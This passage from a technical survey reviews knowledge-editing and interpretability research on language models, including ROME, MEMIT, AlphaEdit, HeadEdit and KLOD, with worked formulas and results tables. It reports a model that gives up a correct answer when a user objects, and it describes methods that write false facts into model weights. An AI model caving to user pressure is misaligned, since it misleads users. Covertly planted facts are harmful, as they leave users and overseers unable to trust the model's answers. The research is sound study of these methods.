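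Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the model's 384 attention heads contributed to the margin between the two cities. They picked a head in layer 15 that consistently favoured the memorised city and multiplied its output by −0.7. The model then answered with the memorised city 4 per cent of the time and the city from the prompt 86.2 per cent of the time.

This doesn't mean that one attention head normally decides the answer. If the head contributes $c$ to the memorised city's margin, multiplying its output by $\alpha$ directly changes the margin by $(\alpha - 1)c$. At $\alpha = -0.7$ the change is $-1.7c$, so the intervention removes the head's contribution and subtracts a further 70 per cent of it. Strengthening the same head raised the share of memorised answers only to 50 per cent.

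The attention head's matrix mainly promotes geographical words, so the head doesn't control factual recall in general. When Yu and colleagues applied the same intervention to CounterFact, a set of facts from many fields, both kinds of answer became less common and invalid answers increased.

### Several partial contributions to one token

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, extended direct logit attribution by dividing each attention head's contribution between the positions it attends to. They studied Pythia-2.8B on 106 prompts about ten relations, including the capitals of ten countries, and found four kinds of contribution:

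- Subject heads are attention heads that read the subject and raise tokens related to it, whatever the question. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads read the relation and raise many possible answers. On a capital question, they promote a range of cities, and the country makes little difference.
- Mixed heads read both and favour the correct answer over the alternatives.
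- MLPs at the last position raise many answers that fit the relation, without favouring the correct one.

The following invented contributions for "Australia has the capital city of" show how the right answer can win.

| Component | Canberra | Sydney | Wellington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Relation head | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Mixed head | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLPs at the last position | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
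| Total | 5.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The relation head and the MLPs both raise Wellington's logit more than Canberra's, but Canberra leads by 2.6 in total because every component raises Canberra's logit. Without the subject head, Canberra would still lead, 3.3 to 2.7. Without both the subject head and the mixed head, Wellington would lead, 2.2 to 1.8.

The model's rankings fit this pattern. On the prompt "England has the capital city of", London ranked first, and Kuala Lumpur, Beijing and Dublin were in the top 50 of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. However, the boundaries between the categories in the table are somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge. A head counts as a subject head, for example, if its contribution from the subject is on average more than ten times its contribution from the relation.

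The output head seems to be left with some of the work of combining "Australian" with "capital city" to find Canberra, because the relation heads and the MLPs raise the logits of capitals in general. But many subject and mixed heads already raise the correct answer's logit more than those of other answers that fit the relation, so the model makes much of the link between country and capital before the output head.

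Partial contributions also complicate causal tracing, which measures probabilities rather than logits. Suppose the corrupted run gives Canberra a probability of 1 per cent, and restoring either of two components raises Canberra's logit by 3. Restoring one component brings the probability to 17 per cent, and restoring both brings it to 80 per cent. Testing them one at a time would make each look far less important than it is in combination.

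### Why tracing doesn't show where to edit

Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing an MLP in one of the middle layers with a rank-one update called ROME. The model then gave the new fact, which seemed to confirm the location. But Peter Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), also changed facts by editing weights outside the locations that such methods identify. Geva and colleagues point to this study, and Chughtai and colleagues cite it as a reason not to treat a successful edit in a layer as reliable evidence that the fact is there.

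The residual stream helps explain the discrepancy. Suppose the MLP in layer 5 writes a vector for Canberra at the subject's position, and the vector stays in the stream until attention reads it in layer 30. Restoring the state at any layer from 5 to 29 will then recover the answer, although layers 6 to 29 contributed nothing. Similarly, adding the Sydney vector minus the Canberra vector at any layer before 30 will change the answer to Sydney. Tracing and editing would both succeed across a wide range of layers, and neither would identify layer 5. In a real model, the edit also changes what the layers in between compute, so some places work better than others for reasons unrelated to where the fact is stored.

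The same applies to the output head, where changing Canberra's row can correct an answer whether or not the head ever held the fact.

Reading a link directly from the weights is better evidence that they store it. For example, one attention head in GPT-2 small maps raw country vectors to capitals. Geva and colleagues ran a similar test on the output head. They averaged the raw input vectors of a subject's tokens, applied the output head and looked at the top 50 tokens. Only 4.1 per cent of these were related to the subject in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, compared with almost 50 per cent for the subject's enriched hidden states. This suggests that the output head holds few links from a subject's name to facts about it, although the test counts related words rather than correct capitals, and a final hidden state may encode a country differently from an input vector.

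## Experiments that promote a token at the output

A few studies have changed trained models at the output. In the 2024 study closest to an edit of Canberra's row, Cho and colleagues changed one token's row at a time to make the model produce that token more or less often.

### A token's average probability and its row

The method relies on a link between a token's row and how often the model predicts the token. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives, for token $t$ at text position $x$,

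$$-\ln P(t\mid x) = -w_t\cdot h_x + \ln\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h_x}$$

Averaging over many positions then gives approximately

$$-\ln \bar p_t \approx -w_t\cdot \bar h + B$$

Here $\bar p_t$ is the token's average probability, $\bar h$ is the average final hidden state, and $B$ is the average of the last term, which is the same for every token. The average probability therefore depends on the projection of the token's row onto the average state. Cho and colleagues call this a log-linear relation.

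The approximation replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which is accurate only if the token's probability is similar at every position. It works poorly for "Canberra". If that token has a probability of 0.9 at one position in 1,000 and one in a million everywhere else, its average probability is about 0.0009, but averaging the logarithms gives an estimate of about one in a million.

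Cho and colleagues tested the relation by averaging each model's predictions over 8,192 Wikipedia passages and fitting $-\ln \bar p_t$ as a linear function of the output rows. The adjusted R², the share of variation the fit explains after correcting for the number of coordinates, was 0.89 for GPT-2 and GPT2-XL, 0.86 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.88 for GPT-J. Fitting random numbers instead gave an adjusted R² near zero, so the number of coordinates alone can't explain the result. The fit was less accurate for rare tokens.

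Only a few coordinates were strongly related to average probability. Setting the 30 to 40 per cent least related coordinates to zero left the generated text fairly similar to the original. These coordinates may still matter for facts, because the tests compared general text and average predictions, which would not reveal the loss of a few facts, such as the capitals of some countries.

### Making one token up to 20 times more common

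The editing algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the model on sample text and average its predictions to get $\bar p_t$ for every token.
2. Fit $-\ln \bar p_t = A\cdot w_t + B$ across the vocabulary. If the approximation holds, the slope vector $A$ is close to $-\bar h$.
3. Give each coordinate $i$ a share $\Omega_i$ of the change, with larger shares for coordinates more strongly related to average probability. The shares add up to 1.
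4. To multiply token $t$'s average probability by $r$, add $-\ln(r)\,\Omega_i/A_i$ to coordinate $i$ of its row.

The last step works because the slopes cancel. Writing $\Delta w$ for the whole change to the row,

$$A\cdot\Delta w = -\ln(r)\sum_i \Omega_i = -\ln r$$

This lowers the fitted value of $-\ln \bar p_t$ by $\ln r$, as required. For a twentyfold increase, $\ln r$ is about 3, so the edit raises the token's logit by about 3 when the hidden state equals the average state.

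The shares matter because step 4 divides by the slope, so a coordinate with a slope near zero would need a huge change. In GPT-2, spreading the change equally over all coordinates gave much less accurate results than leaving the model unedited. Putting the whole change in one coordinate also failed. Cho and colleagues suspect that both versions make the row too long.

The algorithm was tested on GPT-2, GPT2-XL and GPT-J with ten randomly chosen tokens, with the aim of raising or lowering each token's average probability by a factor of up to 20. If the edit should multiply that probability by $r$ and actually multiplies it by $\hat r$, the scale error is $|\ln r - \ln\hat r|$. For example, asking for a tenfold increase and getting an eightfold one gives an error of 0.22.

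The table shows the average errors on the text used to find the direction, on other Wikipedia passages and on books. The last column uses MAUVE, a similarity score between 0 and 1, to compare text generated before and after the edit.

| Model and edit | Original sample | Other Wikipedia text | Books | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2, random direction | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 0.96 |
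| GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| GPT-J | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.10 | not measured |

An error of 0.19 means the result was typically off by a factor of 1.2, while GPT2-XL's error of 0.64 means a factor of 1.9. Cho and colleagues don't know why their method worked worse on GPT2-XL than on the larger GPT-J. In GPT-2, even a direction estimated from two passages was accurate enough to be useful.

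The edit barely changed the average probabilities of the remaining tokens. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, was below one millionth in all three models. In GPT-J, which has untied embeddings, this follows largely from the algebra of row edits. The edit could have done more damage in the two GPT-2 models, where the embeddings are tied. But most tokens are rare, so ten chosen at random would seldom appear in the test text. Even at 20 times its usual frequency, a rare token has little effect on the similarity of generated text.

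The experiment shows that one can control a token's overall frequency through its row, but not that one can correct a single fact this way. Suppose Canberra is the right next token at one position in 10,000, and the model gives it a probability of 0.5 there and one in a million elsewhere. Its average probability is then about 0.00005, and multiplying this by 20 gives about 0.001. Even if the model became certain of Canberra wherever it is right, those positions would contribute only 0.0001 to the average, so about nine-tenths of the new probability would have to come from positions where Canberra is wrong.

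The edit is therefore closest to the constant bias discussed earlier. Cho and colleagues describe it as a research tool rather than a practical one, because a filter applied directly to the output would be at least as fast and accurate. They suggest edits restricted to particular prompts as future work. The models are also old (GPT-2 is from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021), and the largest has 6 billion parameters.

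### Keeping a correct answer under pressure

HeadEdit, which changes many logits at once, comes closer to testing factual answers. This method, from He and colleagues (not the team that compared checkpoints), is meant to stop models from abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. It starts with pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompt. For factual questions, the bad response shows the model giving in to the user, and the good one is a correction written by GPT-4.1 mini.

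For each pair, He and colleagues run the model on both responses, summarise the final hidden states of each as one vector, and subtract the good response's vector from the bad one's. They then subtract the average difference from each difference and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the remainder varies most. Up to eight of these directions become the columns of a matrix $V$. Subtracting the average removes features common to all the bad responses, such as their tone, but it can also remove a useful signal. For one model's tool-use edit, they put the average direction back.

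On a new prompt, HeadEdit rescales the final hidden state along these directions with strength $\alpha$, which is equivalent to editing the head:

$$W\left(h - \alpha V V^{\top}h\right) = \left(W - \alpha W V V^{\top}\right)h$$

The left side changes the state and the right side changes the head, but the results are identical because matrix multiplication is linear. HeadEdit leaves the stored head unchanged and applies the edit only when the model generates the first token of its response.

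The first token of a response can change the whole answer. In one example, Gemma-3-4B correctly named Afghanistan as the country that borders Iran, Pakistan, China and three Central Asian states. When the user expressed doubt, the unedited model began by agreeing and changed its answer to Russia. With HeadEdit, the model began its response with "Afghanistan" and kept the right answer.

The test questions came from 200 trivia and common-misconception questions that had not been used to build or tune the edit. In each conversation, the user challenged a correct answer, suggested a wrong one or rejected the right one without evidence. The table gives the percentage of factually correct responses. LoRA-DPO, a comparison method, trains small additions to the model's inner layers on the same pairs.

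| Model | Unedited | HeadEdit | LoRA-DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 47.1 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 25.3 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.7 | 49.4 | 61.0 | 58.5 |

HeadEdit improved accuracy by 5.6 to 9.3 percentage points. It did better than four methods that change hidden states or attention heads inside the network. On Qwen3-4B, however, its lead over the best of them was only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance with so few questions. Training the inner layers worked better than HeadEdit on all three models, by a wide margin on Llama.

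These gains don't show that HeadEdit corrects missing knowledge. When the user challenges an earlier answer, the correct answer is already in the conversation, and the model only has to repeat it. The test also contains no cases in which the user is right, so a model that had become less likely to change its answers when challenged would score well too.

Still, the choice of directions mattered. He et al. compared the learned directions with random ones on Qwen3-4B, scaling both to change the logits by the same overall amount. Only the learned directions consistently improved performance across the three tasks.

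Another experiment applied one of the rival methods at the last layer of Qwen3-4B, changing the state only at the end of the prompt. For factual questions, the vector of logit changes had an average length of 8.34, or roughly 0.02 per token if spread evenly over the vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. The top token never changed, which would be expected if its lead over the next token was usually much larger than 0.02.

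### What else HeadEdit changes

HeadEdit changes nearly every logit, not just that of a single answer such as Canberra, and the logits of tokens with similar rows tend to change together. When He and colleagues listed the largest changes for single directions, they found groups of words related to the task, but also many tokens with no clear connection to it.

Side effects were measured on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Qwen3-4B, the edit for factual pressure lowered MATH-500 accuracy by 5.2 per cent and raised GPQA-Diamond accuracy by 3.8 per cent. The edits for the other two tasks, refusing harmless requests and calling unnecessary tools, mostly had smaller effects. On Gemma and Llama, MATH-500 scores moved by at most 0.8 percentage points. GPQA-Diamond scores rose by 1.4 to 1.9 points on Gemma and fell by 0.6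 to 3.2 on Llama, though Llama's results also varied between repeated runs.

He and colleagues conclude that HeadEdit causes no systematic loss of ability. That is a reasonable reading of the two benchmarks, but neither measures locality as knowledge-editing studies do. An edit could leave maths scores unchanged and still make a model name the wrong capital of New Zealand. HeadEdit also had a more obvious drawback in the tool-use task. On Qwen3-4B, it reduced unnecessary tool calls from 97.8 to 52.9 per cent of the cases where the model didn't need a tool, but it also reduced necessary calls from 99.7 to 80.9 per cent of the cases where the model did need one.

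### Promoting a token only in the right context

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, promoted one token using a condition the network had already learned. They wanted a small model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, which requires predicting "o" after a first character such as a colon. Colons also introduce lists, so making "o" likely after every colon would damage ordinary text.

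Their model had four layers and 67 million parameters. They first split its weight matrices into sums of rank-one pieces, which they call subcomponents. Each subcomponent has a read direction $v$, which determines when it responds, and a write direction $q$, which determines what it adds. For an input $x$ to the matrix, its output is

$$(v\cdot x)\,q$$

The pieces were trained so that only a few would matter on any given input and removing the others would change the output as little as possible, even when an adversarial search selected what to remove. Six pieces in the third layer's MLP responded mainly to the first characters of emoticons and responded little to the same characters elsewhere.

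Bushnaq and colleagues took one of the six and replaced its write direction with the output row for "o", rescaled to a chosen length. They also had to reverse its sign, because $v\cdot x$ is negative for this piece when an emoticon begins. If the fourth layer and the final normalisation changed nothing, the edit would add a vector of some length $c$ along the row $w_o$, and token $t$'s logit would change by

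$$c\,\frac{w_t\cdot w_o}{\lVert w_o\rVert}$$

from this addition. For "o" itself, this is $c$ times the length of its row. Tokens with similar rows would rise as well, so the edit doesn't isolate one logit as a row edit does. It protects other contexts because $c$ is close to zero where the piece doesn't respond.

The edit increased the probability of "o" after emoticon characters. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA, which trains a low-rank addition to a weight matrix, here the same MLP matrix that the edit changed. With 947 examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off than the edit between producing "o" and leaving other predictions alone, both near the emoticons and across the whole dataset. With ten examples, LoRA's trade-off was still better near the emoticons, where it had been trained to limit side effects, but worse across the dataset.

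They say they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons, and that this was the first editing method they tried. A larger model may not have a separate piece for Australia's capital. If it did, one could redirect that piece towards Canberra's row in the output head without changing the head itself. Edits to MLP weights work similarly but construct the condition from the prompt.

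### The missing test of a single fact

There appears to be no published study that edits one fact through the output head alone and then measures other facts. A discouraging hint comes from *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026), which tried to erase whole topics, such as Harry Potter, from language models. The method splits the input vectors of related tokens into shared features and subtracts the features that belong to the topic. On Llama-3.1-8B, this alone lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the erased topics from 84.4 to 45.8 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy on similar topics from 92.4 to 85.4 per cent.

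Suslik and colleagues left the output head unchanged because, in early experiments, even small changes to it had severely damaged the generated text. They give no figures or details, so this is hard to compare with the mild effects that Cho and colleagues found. One possible explanation is that subtracting a feature from a row also changes the row's dot product with the average hidden state, which could make the token much more common everywhere. Cho's algorithm controls this side effect, but an erasure method might not.

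Tracing studies don't show where an edit will work, so they can't replace a direct test. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* examined 652 facts in GPT-J and found that the choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing results did.

A suitable experiment would use models with untied embeddings and change only one row of the output matrix per fact. Some of the edits could come from the counterfactual statements collected by Meng and colleagues. An example in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* (2024) changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, to English. Such edits may need large logit changes because the training data supports the old answer. The experiment should also include real mistakes, where the right answer may already be a close second.

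Each edit should change the answer on rewordings of its own question without changing the answers to other prompts. The edit vector $u$ must therefore raise the new answer's logit by more than the leading token's margin on every rewording, and by less than that margin on every protected prompt. When there are fewer prompts than coordinates in the hidden state, and the prompts' hidden states are linearly independent, some $u$ always satisfies these conditions. Success on the prompts used to calculate the edit would therefore prove little, so the experiment would need to test it on separate rewordings and protected prompts.

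The hardest protected prompts would ask about the same subject, the same relation, or facts for which the new answer is plausible but wrong. For Canberra, these could include Australia's largest city and the capitals of New Zealand and New South Wales. The researchers should record probabilities as well as top answers, and count how often the edited token appears in long samples of ordinary text.

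This would take little compute, because one pass through the model could supply the final hidden states for testing thousands of row edits. The states for 10,000 prompts, at 4,096 two-byte numbers each, would take up about 82 megabytes. Each edit's effect on the first answer token could then be calculated with a dot product. Only longer answers and free text would require running the model again.

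The comparisons should include a constant bias, a vector along the target state, the least-disturbance formula, an MLP edit and ordinary fine-tuning. *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning* combines efficacy, generalisation and locality in a harmonic mean, which penalises a method that fails at one of them. Scores of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.20 have an ordinary average of 0.73 but a harmonic mean of 0.43.

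Increasing the number of edits from one to 1,000 would test the capacity estimates, especially if many of the edits changed the same row, such as the row for "English" in edits about different people's mother tongues. It would also help to report mistakes by the right token's rank before the edit. An edit that works only when the token already ranked near the top would mostly bring out an answer that the earlier layers had almost produced.

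## How knowledge editing methods promote the new answer

Most knowledge editing methods change an MLP matrix in a layer before the output head and leave the head itself unchanged. To change the answer, the edit has to give the final hidden state a larger dot product with the new answer's row of the output head than with the old answer's row.

### ROME: a key, a value and one matrix

An MLP's first matrix, together with a nonlinear function, produces a list of neuron activations, $k$. Its second matrix, $W$, turns them into the output $Wk$. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues, treats $W$ as a linear associative memory and changes only this matrix. To make a model name Sydney as Australia's capital, it takes three steps:

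1. Choose the key. ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "Australia" and records the activations at the last token of the name. The average over 50 random openings is the key, $k_*$.
2. Find the value. At the same position, ROME replaces the MLP's output with a trial vector $z$. It adjusts $z$, with all weights fixed, until the model is likely to complete "The capital of Australia is" with Sydney. The result is the value, $v_*$.
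3. Write the association. ROME changes $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$.

The second step minimises the sum of two terms:

$$-\ln P_z(\text{Sydney}\mid\text{capital prompt}) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid\text{“Australia is a”})\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid\text{“Australia is a”})\big)$$

The first term falls as Sydney becomes more likely. The second grows if the model starts to complete "Australia is a" differently, for example by describing Australia as a city. Meng and colleagues also average the first term over random openings.

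The third step uses the least-disturbance formula derived earlier for an output row:

$$W' = W + r\,u^{\top},\qquad r = v_* - Wk_*,\qquad u = \frac{C^{-1}k_*}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

Here $C$ is the second-moment matrix of keys from Wikipedia text. The vector $u$ has the same formula as in a row edit, with the key $k_*$ in place of the final hidden state $h^*$. For any other key $k$, the MLP's output changes by $(u\cdot k)\,r$, just as a row edit changes one logit by $\delta\,(u\cdot h)$. Both methods therefore protect other prompts by keeping the dot product of $u$ with their keys or hidden states small.

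ROME's key depends mostly on the subject and very little on the question. "The largest city in Australia is" produces a similar key at "Australia", so the edited MLP adds nearly the same vector there as it does when the prompt asks for the capital. Later layers have to use that vector for the capital and ignore it for other questions. The loss tests this on only one other kind of prompt, "Australia is a".

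The same property helps with rewordings. In the earlier example, an edit to Canberra's row failed on "Which city is Australia's capital?" because the final hidden state had changed too much. ROME would probably add its vector there too, since the question still names Australia. A prompt that describes the country without naming it might not produce the key.

A row edit adds a known amount to one logit, whereas ROME adds a vector to the residual stream. Attention and later MLPs then process that vector, so one dot product can't give its effect on Sydney's logit, and ROME has to search for the value. The vector may also change any other logit at every position that can attend to "Australia".

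Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements to edit into models. An edit counts as effective if the new object becomes more probable than the old one. They measured locality by asking the same question about similar subjects for which the old object is correct. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100 per cent for efficacy and 96.4 per cent for generalisation, while locality fell only from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer was equally effective but reduced locality to 40.4 per cent.

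### Adding many facts with MEMIT

MEMIT, a 2023 successor to ROME, inserts thousands of facts in one pass and divides the change among several layers. Put the keys of the new facts in the columns of $K_1$ and their target values in the columns of $V_1$, and let $R = V_1 - WK_1$ be the errors to correct. A matrix generally can't satisfy thousands of facts exactly without large changes, so the method balances accuracy against size by minimising

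$$\lVert \Delta K_1 - R\rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}(\Delta M\Delta^{\top})$$

where $M$ sets the price of a change in each direction. The solution is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(K_1K_1^{\top} + M\right)^{-1}$$

With a single fact and $M = \lambda C$, this becomes $r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}/(\lambda + k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*)$, which approaches ROME's update as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give MEMIT's formula with $M = \lambda I$, which penalizes changes equally in all directions. They say that neither ROME nor MEMIT has an explicit mechanism for protecting other facts. This is wrong for ROME, whose formula includes $C$, which their version leaves out. Their formula for MEMIT may omit a similar term.

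### AlphaEdit: using only free directions

AlphaEdit, from 2025, replaces this price with a prohibition. It collects the keys of facts to protect in a matrix $K_0$ and finds the directions that those keys don't use, which are the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ with eigenvalues that are numerically zero. If $U_0$ contains these eigenvectors, then $P = U_0U_0^{\top}$ removes everything else from a vector, and $PK_0 = 0$. A change of the form $\tilde\Delta P$ then has no effect on a protected key:

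$$(W + \tilde\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

AlphaEdit looks for the $\tilde\Delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert (W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\rVert^2 + \lVert\tilde\Delta PK_p\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\tilde\Delta P\rVert^2$$

where $K_p$ contains the keys of facts from earlier rounds of editing. The three terms fit the new facts, protect the earlier edits and limit the size of the change. The solution is

$$\tilde\Delta P = R\,K_1^{\top}P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + \lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

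For a first edit with one key, AlphaEdit's update simplifies to $r\,(Pk_*)^{\top}/(\lambda + k_*^{\top}Pk_*)$. It selects the fact using only the part of the fact's key that lies in free directions. In the worked example with output rows, the protected states used the first and third coordinates, and the state for the capital prompt was (2, 1, 0). The projection reduces that state to (0, 1, 0), which gives the same edit that the least-disturbance formula approached.

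An edit may still change a fact whose key is missing from $K_0$, because that key may use a direction that appears unused in the sample. Even for sampled facts, the protection may be only approximate, because eigenvalues treated as zero need not be exactly zero.

Suresh and Hariharan ran the official code with 2,000 CounterFact edits per model, in batches of 100. For the first three models in the table, their efficacy, generalisation and locality scores closely matched the published ones. They added the other models. All scores are percentages.

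| Model | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality before | Locality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3 | 93.4 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 94.6 | 78.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 96.1 | 83.4 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 88.8 | 84.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45.3 | 48.2 | 86.1 | 55.2 |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 48.9 | 50.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |

Even where AlphaEdit worked, locality fell by 4 to 21 points. Its guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the prompts that test locality may have keys unlike those in the protected sample.

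For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect a normalisation step after each MLP, which rescales the vector that the edit adds. For Phi-3, they suggest that its merged weight matrices interfere with the search for the subject's key. However, the unedited Phi-3 gave Paris and Berlin about equal probability when the correct answer was Paris, which is hard to believe of a working model of that size. A fault in the test seems more likely, especially since Suresh and Hariharan had already corrected a fault in how it handled Gemma's tokens.

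Suresh and Hariharan also continued to 10,000 edits. After 5,000, all four models scored between 46 and 52 per cent for efficacy, generalisation and locality. Each score depends on which of two objects is more probable, so a model that ranked them at random would get 50 per cent on all three. GPT2-XL and Llama-3.2-3B stayed near that level, but GPT-J's efficacy returned to 97.8 per cent after 10,000 edits. They suggest that the free directions had run out by 5,000. That wouldn't explain GPT-J's recovery, and they leave open whether the recovery is an evaluation error.

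The edited models also often generated incoherent text, even after 2,000 edits. Replacing a faulty text-generation function improved the unedited models' output but not the edited models'. The study did not establish whether the remaining problem came from the code or from AlphaEdit itself. In either case, a model can rank the new object above the old one on nearly every test prompt and still write incoherently about it.

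### What a gradient writes into an MLP

Fine-tuning and ROME's search for a value both follow gradients, which show how to change a vector or a weight to make the new answer more likely. In *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), the researchers read these gradients as tokens. At the final hidden state, the direction that most quickly increases the log-probability of token $t$ is

$$(1-p_t)\,w_t - \sum_{v\neq t} p_v\,w_v$$

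Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.1, and someone trains it to answer Sydney. Training pushes the vector entering the output head in the direction of 0.9 times Sydney's row of that head, minus 0.7 times Canberra's row, minus small multiples of the other tokens' rows. Backpropagation carries this mixture through the residual stream to every earlier layer, together with other signals that pass through the layers in between.

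One training step changes an MLP in two ways, which Katz and colleagues call "imprint and shift". It adds copies of the MLP's input states to the first matrix or subtracts them from it, which changes how strongly the neurons respond to similar states. It also shifts the second matrix's output towards the new answer, which at the last position means towards Sydney's row and away from Canberra's. This update usually lowers Canberra's logit, which a row edit that promotes Sydney would leave unchanged.

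Katz and colleagues applied the logit lens to the gradients and found this pattern in real models. When they trained GPT2-XL to complete "Pikachu is a type of" with "music", the update at the last position added the direction for "music" in most layers and subtracted the direction for "Pokémon" in the last few. When they trained Llama-2-7B to complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris", the update promoted "Paris" and suppressed "Barcelona" and "Argentina". At the end of Messi's name, it promoted "France".

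The gradient suppresses whatever the model was about to output, which may not be the old answer. In a sample of 100 CounterFact prompts, the models gave the original object about 16 per cent of the time, and their wrong answers were mostly words such as "a" and "the". The lens is also less reliable in early layers, and the algebra leaves out normalisation.

They then tried an edit that skips the gradient and writes the new answer's output row directly into an MLP. If $x$ is the list of neuron activations at the last position of the prompt, the change to the second matrix is

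$$\Delta W = \eta\,w_t\,x^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. On another prompt with activations $x'$, the MLP's output moves by $\eta\,(x\cdot x')$ times the output row. The emoticon edit described earlier worked in a similar way.

The table shows results for 1,000 single edits to GPT2-XL. Here an answer counts only if it is the model's top prediction, so the scores are lower than those Meng and colleagues reported.

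| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 |
| Output row written into layer 35 | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 |
| Fine-tuning of layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 |

Editing the output row worked as well as ROME on the edited prompts, but it generalised less well and nearly halved the number of correct answers about similar subjects. Two differences from ROME could explain this. The edit takes its key from the end of the prompt rather than from the subject, so rewording the prompt changes the key more. It also omits $C^{-1}$, so it has the same weakness as an output-row edit along the target hidden state.

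Katz and colleagues present the method as a case study and warn that it may shift outputs rather than edit knowledge. It is still useful evidence about promoting a single token, because the token's row is enough to change the top answer on almost every edited prompt.

### Recovering the new answer from the weights

A ROME edit leaves a strong trace of the new object. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to name the object of an edit from the edited matrix, without the prompt or the original matrix. They gave each model five meaningless new tokens as input, inserted an edited matrix, and trained the other weights in that layer so that the model would output the matching object. They trained on 600 edited matrices whose objects were known.

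The method identified the right object from new matrices edited with ROME 99.4 per cent of the time for GPT2-XL, 97.6 for GPT-J, 96.5 for Llama-3-8B and 91.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was between 87.5 and 99.7 per cent for relations absent from the training set. In these tests, each matrix contained one edit, and the researchers knew which layer the edit had changed. CounterFact has only 749 different objects, which makes guessing easier than if any name were possible, although accuracy fell only slightly on a second data set with longer objects.

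Youssef and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to overfitting, meaning that ROME makes the new object far more likely than necessary. They could often undo an edit by splitting the edited matrix into rank-one pieces with a singular value decomposition and removing one or more of the largest. In GPT2-XL, removing the largest piece restored the original next token for 87 per cent of edits, and removing the eleven largest restored it for 94.5 per cent. The best result for Qwen2.5-7B was 62.9 per cent.

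Facts a model learns in ordinary training may not leave the kind of trace that a ROME edit does. Recovering an edited object therefore shows where ROME wrote it, but it doesn't show that one could read Australia's capital from an unedited MLP in the same way.

### KLOD: stopping at a target probability

If overfitting is part of the problem, an edit could stop once the new answer is likely enough. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, August 2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that does this and also tries to preserve the relative probabilities of all other tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises $-\ln p_t$, which keeps rewarding a higher $p_t$ however likely the answer already is. This loss can also fall because the model lowers other tokens' logits, and nothing in it requires those logits to fall by the same amount, so the tokens' relative probabilities can change.

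KLOD minimises the sum of three terms, each averaged over the relevant positions:

$$L = \max\!\left(0,\ \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} - \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right) + 0.6\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0\,\|\,q) + 1.2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\|\,p)$$

The first term is zero once the new answer reaches a probability of $\alpha$, normally 0.85. The second term applies only at positions where the model should produce the answer. It compares $q_0$ and $q$, the distributions before and after the edit with the new answer's token removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The third term compares the full distributions, $p_0$ and $p$, at the other positions in the prompt.

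The table gives results after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. LocFT-BF is ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP matrix, and OVERTONE is a variant meant to reduce overfitting. Locality is the percentage of unrelated predictions that match the original model's. This measure is stricter than the one in the AlphaEdit reproduction.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
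| ROME | 15.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3 | 59.4 | 15.8 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| OVERTONE | 99.8 | 58.1 | 1.8 |
| KLOD | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 |

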